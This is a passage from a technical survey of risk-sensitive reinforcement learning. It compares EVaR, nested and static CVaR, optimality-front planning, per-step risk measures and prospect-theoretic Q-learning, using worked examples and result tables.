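With discounting, the $\lambda$ of the exponential utility shrinks towards 0 over time, so Hau and colleagues handle infinite horizons by following the cautious plan for $T'$ steps and then switching to the policy with the best mean. If the possible returns span a range $\Delta$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{|\lambda|\,\gamma^{2T'}\Delta^2}{8}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = -0.01$, about 240 steps are enough to keep the loss below 0.1. For the nested version, which keeps $\lambda$ fixed, *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives bounds on the number of samples needed for learning that grow exponentially in $|\lambda|/(1-\gamma)$.

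Discounting by $\gamma$ gives the same expected return as ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) notes that this equivalence fails for risk measures. For example, a reward of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a discounted return of exactly 10. If the episode instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the undiscounted return has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 9.5.

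The same paper proves that without discounting, a stationary policy is optimal for both the exponential utility and EVaR, because $\lambda$ no longer changes with time. Nested CVaR can be minus infinity in this setting. Suppose the agent loses 1 per step until the episode ends, again with probability 0.1 after each step. The mean return is −10 and the static CVaR at level 0.5 is about −16.6. Under the nested measure, the adversary can raise the probability of continuing from 0.9 to 1 at every step, so the value is minus infinity. The exponential utility is also minus infinity when $\lambda$ is about −0.105 or lower, but the search for EVaR can use values closer to zero, where the utility is finite.

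### How well the exponential family approximates other measures

Hau and colleagues tested their EVaR method on five small problems with 100 steps. The table shows the static CVaR at level 0.1, estimated from 100,000 episodes. The risk-level recursion is the flawed CVaR method of Chow and colleagues.

| Problem | Maximising EVaR | Maximising the mean | Maximising nested CVaR | Risk-level recursion |
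|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | −4.62 | −4.56 | −10.00 | −4.83 |
| Gambler's ruin | 7.87 | 5.47 | 0.00 | 8.27 |
| Inventory 1 | 76.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Inventory 2 | 195 | 193 | 135 | 82 |
| River swim | 382 | 379 | 217 | 101 |

On all five problems, the agent that maximised nested CVaR had a worse static CVaR than the agent that ignored risk. The agent that maximised EVaR had the best static CVaR on three problems, did slightly worse than the agent that ignored risk on machine replacement, and did worse than the risk-level recursion on gambler's ruin. It took one to six seconds per problem, compared with 15 to 780 for the risk-level recursion. The experiments do not include planning with the running total, so they do not show how far EVaR was from the best possible CVaR.

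Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use the exponential family more directly. They compute every policy that is optimal for some $\lambda$ between a chosen minimum and 0, a set they call the optimality front. They then evaluate each one on the measure the user cares about and keep the best. The set is finite because the best policy stays the same over intervals of $\lambda$. At the boundary between two intervals, the policy typically changes its action in only one state at one time step.

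Their algorithm finds the boundaries by skipping ranges of $\lambda$ in which the best action cannot change. In a one-step problem where the best action beats the second best by $u$ and the rewards span a range $\Delta$, the best action stays best until $\lambda$ has changed by at least the fraction $u/\Delta$ of its value. The algorithm therefore takes small steps only near a boundary. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a uniform grid.

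This method solves the three-option problem on which the risk-level recursion failed. The gamble for 600 is best for $\lambda$ between −0.0014 and 0, the option that pays −100 or 300 is best between −0.0061 and −0.0014, and the certain 0 is best below −0.0061. All three are on the front, so the agent finds the best CVaR, 50, by comparing their CVaRs.

But the front contains only Markov policies, and the best policy may need to remember past rewards. Marthe and colleagues measured how much this restriction worsens results in a ten-step inventory problem, where the front had 20 policies. The table shows the probability that the return is at or below a threshold, where the threshold is a fraction of the best mean return.

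| Policy | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.33 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the front | 0.0000126 | 0.000084 | 0.00326 |
| Best mean | 0.000111 | 0.000424 | 0.00573 |
| Nested threshold probability | 0.00154 | 0.00837 | 1 |
| True optimum, with running total | 0.00000063 | 0.0000082 | 0.00079 |

At the lowest threshold, the front reduced the risk by a factor of about nine compared with maximising the mean, but the true optimum was 20 times better still. At the highest threshold, the front was about four times worse than the optimum. The nested version was worse than maximising the mean at every threshold, and at the highest its policy was certain to miss the target.

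For CVaR, the differences were smaller. At level 0.05, the front reached 32.54, the EVaR search 32.28, the mean 31.45 and nested CVaR 30.00. Marthe and colleagues do not give the optimum for CVaR.

They recommend the method for problems with many different rewards, where the running total takes too many values to track. These can also be the problems where memory helps most. Marthe and colleagues attribute the large gap in the inventory problem to random rewards at every step, which make the distance to the threshold vary widely. They report that the gap can become insignificant when rewards are scarce. The method also requires a known model.

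### Judging each reward separately

Another group of substitutes applies a risk measure to single rewards instead of the return. Two policies for a 100-step episode illustrate the difference. The alternating policy receives rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so its return is always 50. The persistent policy receives either 0.4 at every step or 0.6 at every step, depending on one fair coin toss at the start, so its return is 40 or 60. The single-reward variance and CVaR are calculated for the reward at a randomly chosen step. The CPT values use Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, with a reference point of 50 for the return and 0.5 for each reward.

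| Measure | Alternating | Persistent | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the return | 0 | 100 | Alternating |
| Variance of a single reward | 0.25 | 0.01 | Persistent |
| CVaR of the return, level 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Alternating |
| CVaR of a single reward, level 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | Persistent |
| CPT value of the return | 0 | −4.6 | Alternating |
| Sum of the CPT values of the rewards | −34 | −8 | Persistent |

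All three per-step measures reverse the ranking because they don't account for how rewards at different steps combine. They penalise fluctuations that cancel out, but hardly penalise a long run of slightly bad rewards.

Lorenzo Bisi and colleagues proposed the variance of single rewards, which they call reward volatility, in 2020. If $m$ is the average reward per step, the agent can plan with the adjusted reward $R - c(R-m)^2$ on the original state and adjust $m$ in an outer search. The substitute is safe in one direction. Without discounting, the variance of the return satisfies

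$$\mathrm{Var}(G) \le T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T (R_t - m)^2\Big],$$

so low volatility guarantees a return with low variance. For the persistent policy, both sides equal 100. For the alternating policy, the bound is 2,500 and the variance is 0, so an agent that minimises volatility may reject a policy with no risk at all.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that run indefinitely, such as a machine that needs occasional replacement. Their objective is the CVaR of the cost in a single period once the system has reached steady state. They state that this criterion does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. It suits an operator who cares about how often bad periods occur and how bad they are, rather than the total cost accumulated over time.

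The objective has a recursion on the original state for any fixed threshold $y$. In terms of rewards, each step contributes

$$y - \frac{\max(y-R,\,0)}{\alpha},$$

and the agent maximises the long-run average of these contributions. The right threshold is the VaR of a single reward under the agent's own policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. The learning algorithm updates an estimate of this VaR, a table of action values and the policy together, from one continuous run. The policy changes slowly enough for the VaR estimate to keep up.

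Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if, late in training, it comes close enough to one where the best action is strictly better than the others. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, their method ended closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier algorithm for the same objective.

For prospect theory, the simplest substitute replaces each reward with its CPT value given the current state and action, then maximises the sum by ordinary planning. Every step has its own reference point, so the planner doesn't need a running total. This objective may describe people who react to each gain or loss as it arrives, but the table shows that it can contradict the CPT value of the total reward.

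Q-learning can also treat positive and negative update errors differently. In the method that Delage traces to Yun Shen and colleagues (2014), the agent applies a function to each error before using it. For instance, it may multiply negative errors by 2.25, the loss-aversion factor in prospect theory. The estimate then settles where the weighted errors average to zero. For one toss of the coin that pays 0 or 1, the estimate $v$ satisfies $1 - v = 2.25v$, so $v$ is about 0.31.

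This balance point is an expectile, and the algorithm optimises its nested form. For the 100 tosses, the nested expectile is 30.8, while the same expectile of the whole return is 48.4. An expectile minimises an average loss, so the agent can update its estimate from one sampled transition at a time. Expectiles are the only coherent tail risk measures that minimise an average loss. Because CVaR does not, an agent that learns nested CVaR from samples also has to estimate the VaR.

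Vivek Borkar and Siddharth Chandak's prospect-theoretic Q-learning (2021) distorts the estimated future reward around a reference point. It applies the distortion again at every step, so it computes a nested value rather than the cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value of the return.
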